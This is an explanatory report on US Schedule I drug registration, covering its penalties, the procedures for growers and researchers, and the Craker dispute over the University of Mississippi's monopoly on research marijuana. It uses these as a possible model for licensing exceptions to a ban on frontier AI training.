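# Schedule I Drug Registration as a Model for Banning Frontier AI Training with Licensed Exceptions

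## What Schedule I bans and whom it exempts

Congress passed the Controlled Substances Act, the main federal drug control law in the United States, as Title II of the *Comprehensive Drug Abuse Prevention and Control Act of 1970*. Section 401 makes it a crime to knowingly or intentionally manufacture a controlled substance, and the Act defines manufacturing to include planting, cultivating, growing and harvesting. A person who grows 1,000 marijuana plants faces at least ten years in federal prison. Under Section 303, however, the Attorney General "shall register" an applicant to manufacture marijuana if the registration is consistent with the public interest and the country's treaty obligations.

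Because the statute uses the word "shall", the Attorney General must register any applicant he or she judges to meet the two conditions. A registered grower who keeps to the terms of the registration commits no offense, because section 401 begins "Except as authorized by this title".

Federal drug control is older than the Act. *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025), a Congressional Research Service report, traces it to tariffs, import controls and labeling rules for opium and coca products. The Harrison Narcotics Tax Act of 1914 put the legal trade in narcotics under federal oversight and set criminal penalties for the illicit trade. Congress later extended control to marijuana, depressants, stimulants and hallucinogens, and in 1970 it replaced nearly all of these laws with a single framework, the Act. In the Act's opening findings, Congress states that many controlled drugs have "a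 useful and legitimate medical purpose" and that their illegal manufacture and improper use do substantial harm to health and welfare.

### The five schedules

The Act applies to drugs on five lists, called schedules. A drug's schedule determines how tightly the government controls it and, in large part, how severely courts punish unauthorized dealings in it. Each schedule has its own required findings.

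| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use in the US | Further finding | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | None | No accepted safety for use under medical supervision | Heroin, LSD, marijuana |
| II | High | Yes, sometimes with severe restrictions | Abuse may lead to severe dependence | Cocaine, fentanyl, methadone |
| III | Less than I and II | Yes | Abuse may lead to moderate or low physical dependence, or high psychological dependence | Anabolic steroids |
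| IV | Low relative to III | Yes | Abuse may lead to limited dependence relative to III | Phenobarbital |
| V | Low relative to IV | Yes | Abuse may lead to limited dependence relative to IV | Preparations with small amounts of codeine |

Schedules I and II both require a high potential for abuse, but only Schedule II drugs have an accepted medical use. Cocaine and fentanyl are in Schedule II because they are used in American medicine, so Schedule I is not simply a list of the most harmful drugs. Since a Schedule I drug has no accepted medical use, doctors may not prescribe it, and people may lawfully produce, dispense and possess it only for federally approved research. The exemption for researchers and their suppliers is small but important, because evidence that could move a drug out of Schedule I has to come largely from research, and researchers need someone who may lawfully make the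 drug.

Congress itself put marijuana in Schedule I in 1970. The placement was provisional at first. Health officials had asked for it pending the "completion of certain studies", as Judge Howard (2013) noted in *Craker v. Drug Enforcement Administration*, a decision of the federal appeals court in Boston. Marijuana as a whole stayed in Schedule I until April 2026, when the Justice Department (2026) moved federally approved marijuana medicines and state-licensed medical marijuana to Schedule III.

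Congress can add a drug to the schedules, move it between them or remove it by passing a law. The Attorney General can do the same by regulation, after giving interested parties an opportunity for a hearing. Before starting to control a drug or to remove it from the schedules, the Attorney General must ask the Secretary of Health and Human Services for a scientific and medical evaluation. The Secretary's recommendations bind the Attorney General on scientific and medical matters, and if the Secretary advises against controlling a drug, the Attorney General may not control it. Successive Attorneys General have delegated most of this work to the Administrator of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), an agency within the Justice Department, while keeping the power to act on scheduling directly.

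A drug can enter Schedule I much faster than it can leave. DEA may put an unscheduled drug in Schedule I on 30 days' notice to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The order lasts two years, with a possible third, and no court may review it. A petition to move a drug to a less restrictive schedule must go through the ordinary procedure. Such petitions wait about nine years on average for a decision, according to plaintiffs in a 2019 federal appeal whose figures the Congressional Research Service cites.

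A ban based on a list misses substances that nobody has listed yet, so Congress added a rule on analogues. The law treats a substance as a Schedule I drug if it closely resembles a Schedule I or II drug in chemical structure or effects, lacks federal approval, and is meant for human consumption. Lighter controls apply to certain ingredients, such as the ephedrine used to make methamphetamine. Sellers of these "listed chemicals" must record and report transactions and stay within limits on sales to each buyer.

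### Registration and the closed system

The Congressional Research Service describes the Act as combining two overlapping legal schemes. The registration scheme sets the terms on which people may work with controlled drugs. The trafficking scheme makes it a crime to produce, distribute or possess them outside those terms.

A registration is DEA's permission to handle a controlled drug for a stated activity at a stated place. A registration to make Schedule I or II drugs covers only the drugs listed on it, up to the quantity DEA has allotted the holder for the year. A company that makes controlled drugs at two principal sites needs two registrations. Manufacturers and distributors must renew every year, while those who dispense drugs to patients or research subjects renew every one to three years. The holder cannot transfer a registration without DEA's written consent, and the registration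 ends if the holder dies or goes out of business.

The main kinds of registrant are:

- Manufacturers, who make, process or package a drug, or grow it if it is a plant. A bulk manufacturer produces a drug in quantity for others, and a marijuana grower who supplies researchers is one.
- Distributors, who deliver drugs to other registrants.
- Practitioners, a category that takes in doctors, pharmacies and hospitals, and also scientific investigators. For a Schedule I drug, the practitioner is normally a researcher.

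Importers and exporters register under a companion part of the 1970 legislation. The tests differ by type of applicant. For a Schedule I manufacturer, DEA weighs six public-interest factors.

Some people may handle controlled drugs without their own registration, including employees of a registrant acting in the normal course of their work, carriers and warehouse staff, and patients who obtained a drug lawfully. A scientist may also work under the registration of a colleague at the same institution. The colleague must give DEA the scientist's name and accept responsibility for what the scientist does with the drug, and DEA has 30 days to object.

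Registered researchers may also make small quantities of the drug they study, for use in that research, without registering as manufacturers. Congress excluded growing marijuana from this allowance, so a researcher who studies marijuana must either register separately as a manufacturer or find a supplier registered as one.

DEA calls the result a closed system, in which a controlled drug may pass only between registrants, who record every transfer, until it reaches a patient or is destroyed. A controlled drug that doctors can prescribe goes from a registered manufacturer to a registered distributor, then to a registered pharmacy and the patient. A Schedule I drug skips the pharmacy and goes no further than the researcher and the research subjects.

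The main purpose of these controls is to prevent diversion, the movement of a drug from the registered system to unauthorized people. The Congressional Research Service sets out what registrants must do:

- take an inventory of their controlled drugs every two years and keep records of everything they make, receive or deliver;
- transfer Schedule I and II drugs only against a written order from the recipient, with a copy to DEA;
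- in the case of manufacturers and distributors, store these drugs in a safe, steel cabinet or vault that as few employees as possible can enter.

Under its regulations, DEA also aims to inspect every manufacturer of Schedule I and II drugs once a year. Each year it sets quotas that cap how much of each drug the country as a whole and each manufacturer may produce, on the reasoning that surplus stock is more likely to be diverted to illegal use.

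Registrants who break these rules do not usually commit a crime. The DEA can send them a warning, impose a fine, or suspend or revoke their registration. If a registrant knowingly broke the rules, prosecutors may bring charges, and an individual's first conviction generally carries a fine or up to a year in prison.

### Penalties for unregistered production

Outside the system the consequences are of a different order. A person who ought to register and does not is open to prosecution under the trafficking provisions, and for the manufacture of most Schedule I drugs the maximum sentence is 20 years even where no minimum quantity is involved. Larger quantities bring mandatory minimum sentences. Marijuana has its own scale, which runs partly by weight and partly by the number of plants. For a first offense in which nobody dies or suffers serious injury, the current text gives these terms for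 plants:

| Marijuana plants | Prison term | Maximum fine, individual | Maximum fine, organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 10 years to life | $10 million | $50 million |
| 100 to 999 | 5 to 40 years | $5 million | $25 million |
| 50 to 99 | Up to 20 years | $1 million | $5 million |
| Fewer than 50 | Up to 5 years | $250,000 | $1 million |

General federal sentencing law can raise the fines further. In the two upper bands, the judge may not suspend the sentence or grant probation. One earlier conviction for a serious drug or violent felony raises the ten-year minimum to 15 years, and two raise it to 25. Attempt and conspiracy are also crimes. Possession without intent to distribute can bring up to a year in prison and a fine of at least $1,000.

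Under these provisions, growing any amount of marijuana without registration is an offense, though the number of plants affects the sentence.

Registrants can still be prosecuted for trafficking. In *United States v. Moore* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the use of the trafficking provisions against a registered doctor who had handed out large amounts of methadone after inadequate examinations. It held that registered physicians are liable when they act outside the usual course of professional practice. Under *Ruan v. United States* (2022), once defendants show that they had authority to dispense controlled drugs, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendants knew they were acting without authorization, or intended to.

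For marijuana, the treaty obligations in Section 303 come from the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a 1961 United Nations treaty. Its parties agreed to limit the drugs it covers to medical and scientific use and to punish other dealings in them. According to Howard's summary of Articles 23 and 28, a government that permits marijuana growing must have one or more agencies that license growers, designate where they may plant, and buy and take possession of each year's crop.

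### Why the law bears on AI training

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would similarly combine a general ban on frontier AI training with a narrow exemption. Frontier AI training means training models at or beyond the most capable level that exists. Lawmakers cannot measure a model's abilities before it is trained, so a ban may instead cover training runs above a compute threshold, a set number of arithmetic operations. Unlike the plant counts in the drug law, a compute threshold would decide whether the ban applies at all. The strictest of these proposals would license a single developer to carry out frontier AI training. Anyone drafting such a ban would have to decide who grants the exemption, what test applicants must meet, and how many may hold it. Congress answered versions of these questions for drugs in 1970, and for about fifty years DEA registered only one marijuana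 grower to supply researchers, the University of Mississippi, despite objections from applicants who wanted to be the second.

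## How researchers and growers get registered

A scientist needs a DEA registration to study marijuana lawfully, and so does whoever grows it. Both apply on Form 225 but must meet different standards. A grower must prove that the registration would be consistent with the public interest and the country's treaty obligations. For a researcher, the health department ordinarily judges the scientist and the study, and DEA may then refuse only on one of five grounds that Congress has listed.

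### The grower's application

A prospective grower files Form 225, pays a fee and shows DEA a state license to grow marijuana, or explains why the state does not require one. Manufacturers pay $3,699 and researchers $296, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Registration Process for Medical Practitioners* (2026). DEA described the later steps in the Federal Register's *Controls To Enhance the Cultivation of Marihuana for Research* (2020), the rule that set the present procedure for marijuana:

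1. DEA sends the applicant a questionnaire, which the applicant must return within 10 business days.
2. DEA publishes a notice of the application in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and notices. Companies that already make the same class of drug, or have applied to, then have 60 days to comment or object.
3. DEA investigators visit the site and report on it.
4. DEA weighs six public-interest factors and checks the treaty condition.
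5. DEA registers the applicant or starts proceedings to refuse.

In step 2, the people entitled to object are the applicant's present and future competitors. Congress lists the six factors for step 4 as follows:

- Controls against diversion. DEA is to maintain them by limiting bulk manufacture to a number of establishments that can produce "an adequate and uninterrupted supply" under "adequately competitive conditions".
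- Compliance with state and local law.
- Promotion of technical advances in making these drugs, and development of new ones.
- The applicant's convictions for drug offenses.
- Past experience in making controlled drugs, and effective controls against diversion at the site.
- Other factors relevant to public health and safety.

Applicants and DEA have fought in hearings and in court over whether the first factor allows the agency to register only one grower. The fifth factor raises a different problem. Someone who wants to grow marijuana for researchers probably learned how in a state that permits medical or recreational sales, where growing it was still a federal crime. Commenters on the 2020 rule warned that DEA would exclude qualified growers for this reason. DEA replied in the Federal Register that unregistered growing bears on whether it can trust an applicant with a registration, even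 if the applicant obeyed state law. It added that it would judge applications case by case and that no single factor would necessarily decide the outcome. A state-licensed business may still be at a disadvantage against an applicant who has never grown marijuana.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Controls to Satisfy the Requirements of the Act* (2020), which contains DEA's rules for marijuana growers, puts the burden of proof on the applicant. DEA gives particular weight to the applicant's past compliance with the Act, its ability to supply marijuana of high quality and consistent chemical make-up, and evidence that researchers want what it would grow. Applicants usually show demand with a supply agreement, which can be a contract, a purchase order or a letter of intent. The other party must already be registered to study or manufacture marijuana. Applicants who want to grow for their own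 research must hold a Schedule I research registration, and DEA treats an approved study as evidence that their growing is needed.

To meet the treaty condition, DEA buys and takes possession of each crop, though some dispute that this is necessary. Applicants must agree to this arrangement in a memorandum of agreement. In May 2021, DEA sent memoranda to several applicants whose applications appeared to meet the legal standards, and described this as the next step before final approval (DEA, 2021). Applicants have limited room to bargain because DEA may change the terms, according to its *Marihuana Growers Q&A* (2021).

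If DEA intends to refuse an application, it must serve the applicant an order to show cause, which states the factual and legal basis for refusal and cites the laws the applicant has allegedly broken. The applicant has at least 30 days before appearing and may submit a plan to correct the problems during that time. If the applicant requests a hearing, an agency official called an administrative law judge holds a formal one, hears the evidence and recommends a decision, which the DEA Administrator may reject.

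### Deadlines for deciding on growers

Congress originally set no deadlines for this process. In 2015, the Improving Regulatory Transparency for New Medical Therapies Act introduced time limits for some manufacturers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Drug Enforcement Administration Set to Increase Registered Marijuana Manufacturers for Research Purposes*. The current limits cover drugs made only for use in a clinical trial. DEA has 90 days from accepting the application to publish its notice, and 90 days from the end of the comment period to register the applicant or serve an order to show cause. Including the 60 days for comments, the total is 240 days.

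During the 2020 rulemaking, commenters asked DEA to adopt a general deadline for deciding marijuana growers' applications, suggesting periods from 30 days to six months. DEA declined, noting that the comment period alone takes 60 days and that it has limited staff to vet applicants.

Congress then set deadlines in the Medical Marijuana and Cannabidiol Research Expansion Act of 2022. When DEA has published a notice to increase the number of marijuana growers for research, it must approve a completed application or ask for more information within 60 days. Once the information arrives, DEA has 30 days to approve or deny the application, and it must explain a denial in writing.

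The 2022 deadline is weaker than it looks. The 60 days begin only once an application is complete, which requires the applicant to have already been through the ordinary review for Schedule I manufacturers, including the comment period and the six factors. That review is the slowest part of the process. The applicant must also have a working system for storing and tracking Schedule I drugs, which means paying for much of the security before knowing whether DEA will approve the application. Congress also did not make approval automatic if DEA misses the deadline.

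Under the 2020 rule, DEA also does not consider applications that it accepted after January 19, 2021 until it has granted or denied all the earlier ones, except those for clinical trials. That provision was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in July 2026, more than three years after Congress passed the 60-day limit.

The last stage of registration can take about two months when nobody objects. DEA registered Groff NA Hemplex 63 days after publishing notice of its application, according to *Bulk Manufacturer of Controlled Substances Registration* (2026), dated January 28. A DEA notice of the same title, dated June 25, gives 69 days for the Usona Institute. In both cases, 60 of those days were the comment period. DEA had also tested each applicant's physical security, checked its compliance with state and local law, and reviewed its background.

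These intervals leave out the time before publication. That stage lasted 36 days for the Scottsdale Research Institute in Arizona, which applied on January 8, 2026, to grow marijuana in bulk (Federal Register, 2026). The intervals also don't necessarily apply to newcomers, because growers must register again every year and DEA publishes notices for established ones too. For example, the Federal Register carried a notice for the University of Mississippi's research center, which applied on September 8, 2025.

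### The researcher's application

A researcher who wants to study a Schedule I drug submits a protocol, the written plan of the study. Under the ordinary procedure DEA refers the application to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who decides whether the scientist is qualified and whether the protocol has merit. In judging the protocol the Secretary consults DEA on safeguards against diversion. If the Secretary approves, DEA may refuse only if it finds that the applicant:

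- falsified an application;
- has a felony conviction related to controlled drugs;
- has lost a state license;
- has done something that would make the registration contrary to the public interest; or
- is excluded from federal health programs.

Congress set no time limit for this procedure in the Act. The researcher also needs the state's permission to do the work and, for a trial in people, an investigational new drug exemption from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The exemption allows doctors to give an unapproved drug to trial subjects, but it does not replace a DEA registration.

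The 2022 Act created a separate registration route for marijuana researchers. The applicant's protocol must have passed review by the FDA, by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) or another federal agency that funds research, or under DEA's regulations for Schedule I protocols. The applicant must also show DEA that the safeguards against diversion are adequate, including storage secure enough for the amount of marijuana involved. DEA has the same 60- and 30-day deadlines as for growers, and may refuse only if it finds the registration inconsistent with the public interest.

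The 2022 Act also made it easier to change a marijuana study once it is under way. Researchers do not have to notify DEA of a change that leaves the drug's type, quantity, source and handling unchanged. To change the type, source or storage conditions, they must give 30 days' notice, and may go ahead if DEA does not object. DEA may object only if the change calls for more security. If only the quantity increases, researchers may proceed once they receive confirmation that the notice has arrived, although DEA has 10 days to object.

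The HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025 applied a similar idea to first applications. According to DEA's *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission*, the law permanently placed fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I. Any laboratory that studies those substances now needs a Schedule I registration, but the Act also eased the terms for researchers. Its new procedure covers every Schedule I drug, including marijuana, but only for research that uses a drug with an FDA exemption or that the health, defense or veterans departments conduct or fund.

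The researcher sends DEA a notice instead of the ordinary application. The notice names the drug and the quantity, identifies the grant or FDA application, and shows that state law permits the work. A researcher who already holds a Schedule I or II research registration may start 30 days later. For anyone else, the notice counts as the application, and DEA has 45 days to register the researcher or serve an order to show cause.

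| Route | Who reviews the study | DEA's time limit | If DEA does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, any Schedule I drug | Health department | None in the Act | Researcher waits |
| Marijuana (2022 Act) | FDA, a federal funding agency, or review under DEA's regulations | 60 days, then 30 after any further information | Researcher waits |
| Notice, scientist with a Schedule I or II research registration (2025 Act) | FDA or the federal department behind the research | 30 days | Researcher may start |
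| Notice, scientist without one (2025 Act) | FDA or the federal department behind the research | 45 days | Researcher waits |

Delay at DEA favors the applicant only in the third row. Congress gave that advantage to researchers DEA had already vetted, whose work a federal department was backing or the FDA had reviewed. A privately funded laboratory with no FDA exemption still has to use the ordinary route, or the marijuana route if it studies marijuana.

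The 2025 Act made several smaller changes:

- One registration can cover several research sites in the same city or county, if one institution controls them all and the researcher tells DEA about each.
- A researcher who adds a second drug from the same schedule, or from a less strict one, does not need a new inspection.
- If DEA puts a drug in Schedule I while a scientist with a Schedule I research registration is studying it, the scientist may carry on, but must apply to cover the new drug within 90 days. If DEA moves to refuse, the scientist can have a hearing within 45 days of asking.
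- If DEA handles applications for a particular drug differently from others in its schedule, it must publish the drug's name and the special process.

### Quotas, storage and renewal

A registered grower still needs a quota for the year. DEA sets a national quota for each drug based on the country's estimated needs for medicine, research, industry, lawful exports and reserve stocks, and manufacturers apply for individual quotas. In setting these, DEA considers how quickly each manufacturer has been selling or using its stock, its inventory, the length of its production cycle, and risks such as strikes and fires. If a company has not made the drug before, DEA considers how much the company can reasonably expect to need.

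If the individual quotas add up to more than the national figure, DEA cuts them all in the same proportion. If a manufacturer has already made more than its reduced quota, DEA deducts the excess the following year. Manufacturers can apply for an increase at any time, so an unexpected order from researchers may not have to wait until January.

Congress requires DEA to set individual quotas by December 1 each year. DEA proposed the 2026 national totals on November 28, 2025 and published the final totals on January 5, 2026, five weeks after the deadline for individual quotas. It received 5,044 comments on the proposal, including some from DEA registrants and chronic pain patients (Federal Register, 2026). Quotas can change in response to research demand. DEA set the final 2026 quotas for the psychedelics psilocybin, psilocyn and DMT higher than it had proposed in November (Marijuana Moment,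 *DEA Boosts Legal Production Levels For Psychedelics Like Psilocybin And DMT*). It had already said that it wanted scientists to be able to study these drugs as possible treatments for depression and post-traumatic stress disorder.

Growers must keep harvested marijuana in a safe or vault that meets DEA's specifications, including how long it must resist a break-in. If a process cannot stop at the end of the day, they must lock the area where the work is in progress. Any alarms that DEA requires must alert a station staffed around the clock. DEA guidance adds a requirement specific to marijuana. Because DEA owns the crop once it takes possession, a grower that gets some back for its own use must keep it apart from DEA's stock, even in the same building.

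The grower must give DEA written notice at least 15 days before harvest. Before shipping marijuana to a customer, the grower must tell DEA the amount and the recipient and get written permission. Under the 2022 Act, growers registered to supply researchers may sell only to people with a Schedule I research registration, for laboratory and animal studies or for trials with an FDA exemption. Before DEA takes the crop, a grower may send out only small samples for chemical analysis by a registered laboratory, which must destroy them afterwards.

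Researchers renew on a shorter version of the application, Form 225a. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that DEA's computer system approved about 1.5 million renewals between fiscal years 2022 and 2024 without staff review. DEA officials could not find any record of a risk assessment for the practice. The audit covered medical practitioners, who make up the great majority of registrants, so it is weak evidence of how carefully DEA treats marijuana growers. In July 2025 DEA had 81 specialists to process applications, below its staffing ceiling of 100, and investigators were helping them keep up with the workload.

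### A laboratory and its supplier

Suppose a university scientist has an NIH grant to test whether a marijuana extract relieves nerve pain in mice. She has never held a Schedule I or II registration, and she wants a variety that no registered grower produces. A company in her state is willing to grow it.

The scientist has to register before the company, because DEA will accept a supply agreement as evidence of demand only if the researcher who signs it is already registered. Because NIH is part of the health department, she can use the notice procedure of the 2025 Act. She sends DEA the name of the drug, the quantity, the grant number and proof that her state permits the research, and DEA has 45 days to register her or serve an order to show cause. If her notice lists the work and the amounts involved, she may make the extract from the plant in her own laboratory, but she may not grow the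 plant.

With her registration in hand, she signs a letter of intent with the company, which files Form 225. Suppose DEA then takes both applications through to delivery without a hearing:

| Step | Who acts | Time limit | Where the limit comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register the scientist or serve an order to show cause | DEA | 45 days | 2025 Act |
| Return the grower's questionnaire | Company | 10 business days | DEA procedure |
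| Publish notice of the company's application | DEA | None | |
| Comment or object | Other manufacturers and applicants | 60 days | DEA regulation |
| Inspect the site, weigh the six factors, settle the memorandum of agreement | DEA and company | None | |
| Approve the completed application or ask for more information | DEA | 60 days | 2022 Act |
| Decide once the information arrives | DEA | 30 days | 2022 Act |
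| Fix the company's quota | DEA | December 1 each year | 1970 Act |
| Give notice of harvest | Company | At least 15 days before | DEA regulation |
| Take possession of the crop | DEA | 4 months after harvest | DEA regulation |
| Permit delivery to the laboratory | DEA | None | |

If DEA published its notice after 36 days, as it did for Scottsdale, and then took the maximum time in the table for comments and a decision, the company would wait 186 days, or about six months, on top of the scientist's 45 days. This assumes that DEA finishes its inspection and review within the comment period, which it is not required to do. Once registered, the company would still need a quota and time to raise a crop before the scientist received anything.

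Much of this process is unnecessary if an existing grower already has the right variety. The scientist would still need her registration and DEA's permission for the delivery, but the company's steps from the questionnaire to the decision would not be needed. The number and range of registered growers therefore matter more to her than the speed of her own application.

To test the extract on patients, she would also need an FDA exemption. A company growing only for that trial could then rely on the 2015 time limits, which require DEA to register it or serve an order to show cause within 240 days.

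### How many hold registrations

The DEA regulates more than two million registrants, most of them medical practitioners. In fiscal year 2025 it served 135 orders to show cause and 41 immediate suspensions, which the Justice Department calls a record.

Only seven growers were registered to produce marijuana for research in March 2023, according to *DEA-Approved Bulk Cannabis Suppliers* (2023), a list for scientists from the National Center for Complementary and Integrative Health (NCCIH), part of NIH. The number may have changed in the more than three years since, as applications such as Scottsdale's have come in.

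A current count of Schedule I researchers is harder to find. When DEA (2019) announced that it would move forward with more growers, it said the number of people registered to study marijuana had grown over the previous two years. The Inspector General's 2026 audit groups researchers with hospitals, distributors, manufacturers and others. Together they paid about $42 million of the $1.8 billion in fees that DEA collected between January 2022 and December 2024.

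News reports have given much larger numbers since the Justice Department moved state-licensed medical marijuana to Schedule III in April 2026. Growers, manufacturers, distributors and laboratories in that trade also apply on Form 225 but choose different drug codes (Cannabis Business Times, *DEA's Schedule III Cannabis Registration Coming Soon*, 2026). By October 30, nearly 7,000 state-licensed businesses had applied (Angell, *Nearly 7,000 Marijuana Businesses Have Applied For Federal Protections*, 2026), and DEA had registered more than 900 dispensaries in seven states (Hasse, *Uncle Sam Just Signed Off on 900 Medical Marijuana Dispensaries*, 2026).

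The legal test helps to explain the difference in scale. Congress requires DEA to register a Schedule III manufacturer unless it finds the registration inconsistent with the public interest, so the applicant prevails when the evidence is evenly balanced. The first factor also covers only effective controls against diversion and does not mention limiting the number of establishments. In April 2026 the Justice Department also opened proceedings on moving the rest of marijuana to Schedule III, with a hearing due to begin on June 29. If marijuana is moved, the Schedule I test will no longer apply to research growers either.

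## One licensed grower or many

The University of Mississippi had a monopoly on growing marijuana for research because it held a federal contract to supply researchers and DEA registered no other grower. No statute gave it the sole right. In 2001 Lyle Craker, a professor of plant and soil sciences at the University of Massachusetts, applied to become the second grower. DEA refused him in 2009, partly because it read one clause in the first public-interest factor the opposite way from how it had read it in other cases.

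### The Mississippi contract

The arrangement is older than the Controlled Substances Act. After chemists worked out the structure of THC, the main psychoactive compound in marijuana, the National Institute of Mental Health offered a contract to grow standardized marijuana for researchers. Norman Doorenbos, who chaired Mississippi's department of pharmacognosy (the study of drugs from natural sources), won it, according to the University of Mississippi's *Marijuana Research*, a timeline of the program. The contract began in 1968. Staff planted the first experimental plot with seeds from countries including Mexico, Korea and Lebanon, then built a secured garden. When Congress passed the Act in 1970, the university already held the permits that earlier federal law required, and it later registered under the new law.

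From 1974 the contract came from the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), the federal health agency that paid for research marijuana and decided who received it. DEA described the contract's terms in its denial of Craker's application (Federal Register, 2009). The university grew, stored, analyzed and shipped the marijuana, and had to keep minimum stocks and supply placebos and cigarettes of set THC strengths. A subcontractor, the Research Triangle Institute, rolled the cigarettes. Between 1974 and 2003 the contractors made more than 920,000 of them.

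The university could not send this marijuana to anyone without NIDA's approval. Until 1999 the health department supplied only researchers with NIH funding. After that, privately funded researchers could buy marijuana at cost if a Public Health Service committee found scientific merit in their study. So the government controlled both who grew research marijuana and who received it, and Craker's backers objected mainly to the latter.

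NIDA put the contract out to bid periodically, and every five years from 1999, but the university kept winning. The University of Mississippi's *Legacy of Research* describes it as the sole US supplier of research-grade cannabis "for decades". Mahmoud ElSohly, who has run the program since the early 1980s, credited the university's expertise and infrastructure in Joseph's *Meet the Federal Government's Pot Dealer* (2016). The terms also made it hard for a newcomer to compete, because for years the contractor had to test marijuana seized by police as well as grow the crop, although it could subcontract the testing. NIDA later dropped the testing from the base contract.

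Joseph put the value of the latest five-year contract at up to $69 million, though the government pays only for the marijuana that research requires. ElSohly said the university still had its last crop, 600 to 800 kilograms grown in 2014. The 12-acre site could produce thousands of kilograms a year.

Under this system, bidders competed to be the sole grower only at each renewal. Between renewals, a researcher who was unhappy with the marijuana, or whom NIDA had turned down, had no other lawful domestic supplier.

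### Craker's case for a second grower

Craker applied on June 28, 2001, to grow marijuana in bulk for federally approved research. His sponsor was the Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies (MAPS), a nonprofit that wanted to develop the marijuana plant into a prescription medicine. MAPS would pay for the growing, and its president, Rick Doblin, would help decide which researchers received the crop. Researchers on MAPS projects would get it free, and others would get it free or for a donation. Judging by DEA's later comparison with the government's stock, Craker planned to grow less than 12 kilograms.

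In a 2003 letter to DEA, Craker argued that privately funded researchers with FDA approval needed a choice of sources and an adequate supply of good marijuana. He declined to bid for the NIDA contract. Winning it would have replaced one sole grower with another and left NIDA in control of distribution. Doblin testified at the hearing that MAPS wanted to get the Public Health Service and NIDA "out of the picture".

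MAPS also had a commercial argument, which did not depend on how much marijuana the university had in its vault. A drug developer needs one unchanging source from the first trial through to sale. Irwin Martin, an expert witness for Craker, testified that a change of source can force a developer to repeat years of studies. The government's expert, David Auslander, thought chemical and stability tests might be enough to show that the old and new products matched, but he agreed that a developer would be in serious difficulty if they did not match. Craker argued that an agency whose mission was to study drug abuse was unlikely to become the long-term supplier of a marijuana medicine.

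Craker also claimed that researchers who told DEA they were satisfied with NIDA's marijuana said privately that they feared losing their supply if they complained. DEA had relied on researchers' answers to its questionnaires. If Craker was right, a survey of people who depend on a sole supplier will tend to overstate their satisfaction. But he offered little proof. He attached a newspaper article and one researcher's letter, and at the hearing he could not recall who had told him of problems with the marijuana.

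### The judge's recommendation

In December 2004 DEA served Craker an order to show cause, proposing to deny his application for registration. Mary Ellen Bittner, a DEA administrative law judge, heard nine days of evidence in August and December 2005. In February 2007 she recommended that DEA register him.

Bittner found DEA precedent for two readings of the first public-interest factor, which includes a clause about "limiting" the number of manufacturers, and she evaluated the application under both.

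Under one reading, DEA can ignore supply and competition if the applicant can prevent diversion. Bittner found in Craker's favor on that reading because she saw "minimal risk of diversion". Nobody had argued that he or his staff were likely to divert the crop, but the government objected to Doblin's role in choosing recipients. Bittner answered that Doblin would never physically possess the marijuana and that Craker would ship it only to researchers with a DEA registration and health department approval.

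The other reading requires DEA to consider supply and competition as well. Bittner also found for Craker on this reading. She considered the supply inadequate because NIDA had refused marijuana to some researchers who already held DEA registrations and the health department's approval. She thought the quality of NIDA's marijuana was generally adequate, and she did not find the stock too small.

She rejected the government's argument that bidding for the contract provided adequate competition. The bidding might meet NIDA's needs, she reasoned, but the question was whether every researcher with a legitimate need could get marijuana. She added that the contract also required testing seized marijuana, which a capable grower might not be able to do.

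Most of the other factors also favored Craker. The exception was technical progress, on which Bittner found too little evidence to decide either way.

### DEA's denial

DEA's deputy administrator, Michele Leonhart, rejected the recommendation in January 2009 on three grounds, each of which she called sufficient by itself. The first was that the registration would conflict with the Single Convention. The second was that Doblin, who would help direct the project, admitted smoking marijuana every week. The third was that Craker had failed to show that either supply or competition was inadequate. When Leonhart refused to reconsider the case in 2011, she retreated somewhat from the second ground, accepting that some controls might deal with the problem.

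That last ground bears on how many growers DEA should register. Leonhart put the burden on the applicant to prove that existing makers do not provide an adequate supply, or do not provide it under adequately competitive conditions. An applicant who proves either has a strong case for registration. If the applicant proves neither, the first factor weighs heavily against registration, even if the applicant's security is good.

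Leonhart argued that the existing supply was adequate. In August 2005 the university held about 1,055 kilograms of marijuana for NIDA, more than ninety times what Craker proposed to grow. Some of it dated from as early as 1997, and the university had apparently grown none for the stock since 2001. NIDA had turned away some researchers, but Leonhart noted that Congress had told the health department to judge the merits of research on Schedule I drugs. In her view, a project that the department found lacking in merit did not count as unmet demand.

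Bittner and Leonhart agreed on how much marijuana was in the vault but disagreed about whose needs counted. Under Leonhart's approach, the health department both decides which requests are legitimate and fills them, so supply is adequate as long as the vault holds enough for the projects the department approves. Bittner counted every researcher who already had the necessary registration and approvals. Her approach could reveal a failure in distribution as well as a shortage, but it gave less weight to the separate scientific review the department had set up for marijuana.

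Leonhart looked at price to assess competition. NIDA gave marijuana free to researchers with health department funding and charged others what it cost to produce. Craker had no evidence that he could supply it for less. Leonhart wrote that MAPS could pay NIDA for the researchers' marijuana if it wanted to help them with the cost, and that Craker should bid for the contract if he thought he could grow a better product.

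Leonhart's concern about diversion was the total number of manufacturers, not any weakness in Craker's plans. She called it "axiomatic" that more bulk suppliers bring a greater risk of oversupply, and therefore of diversion. She found that Craker would have effective controls at his own site, although she noted that he had no experience handling controlled drugs.

In her analysis of the clause, Leonhart supported this claim with the legislative history and the official commentary on the Single Convention, but cited no cases of registered makers diverting drugs. The claim is plausible because each additional site adds staff, shipments and a building to inspect. Oversupply is a weaker reason to limit the number of makers, because DEA's quotas can cap total production however many there are, and Craker's crop would have added little more than one percent to the stock in Mississippi.

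### The argument for a cap

Leonhart's reading of the first factor rested on several features of the law.

- Congress not only named the goal of preventing diversion but also gave a method, "by limiting" the number of makers.
- The parallel factor for Schedules III to V has no such words, so Congress seems to have wanted limits only for the more tightly controlled drugs.
- The fifth factor already covers controls against diversion at the applicant's own site. If the first factor asked only about the same thing, it would add little.
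- DEA must notify existing makers only when someone applies to make or import a Schedule I or II drug. Those makers are well placed to comment on whether the market needs another.

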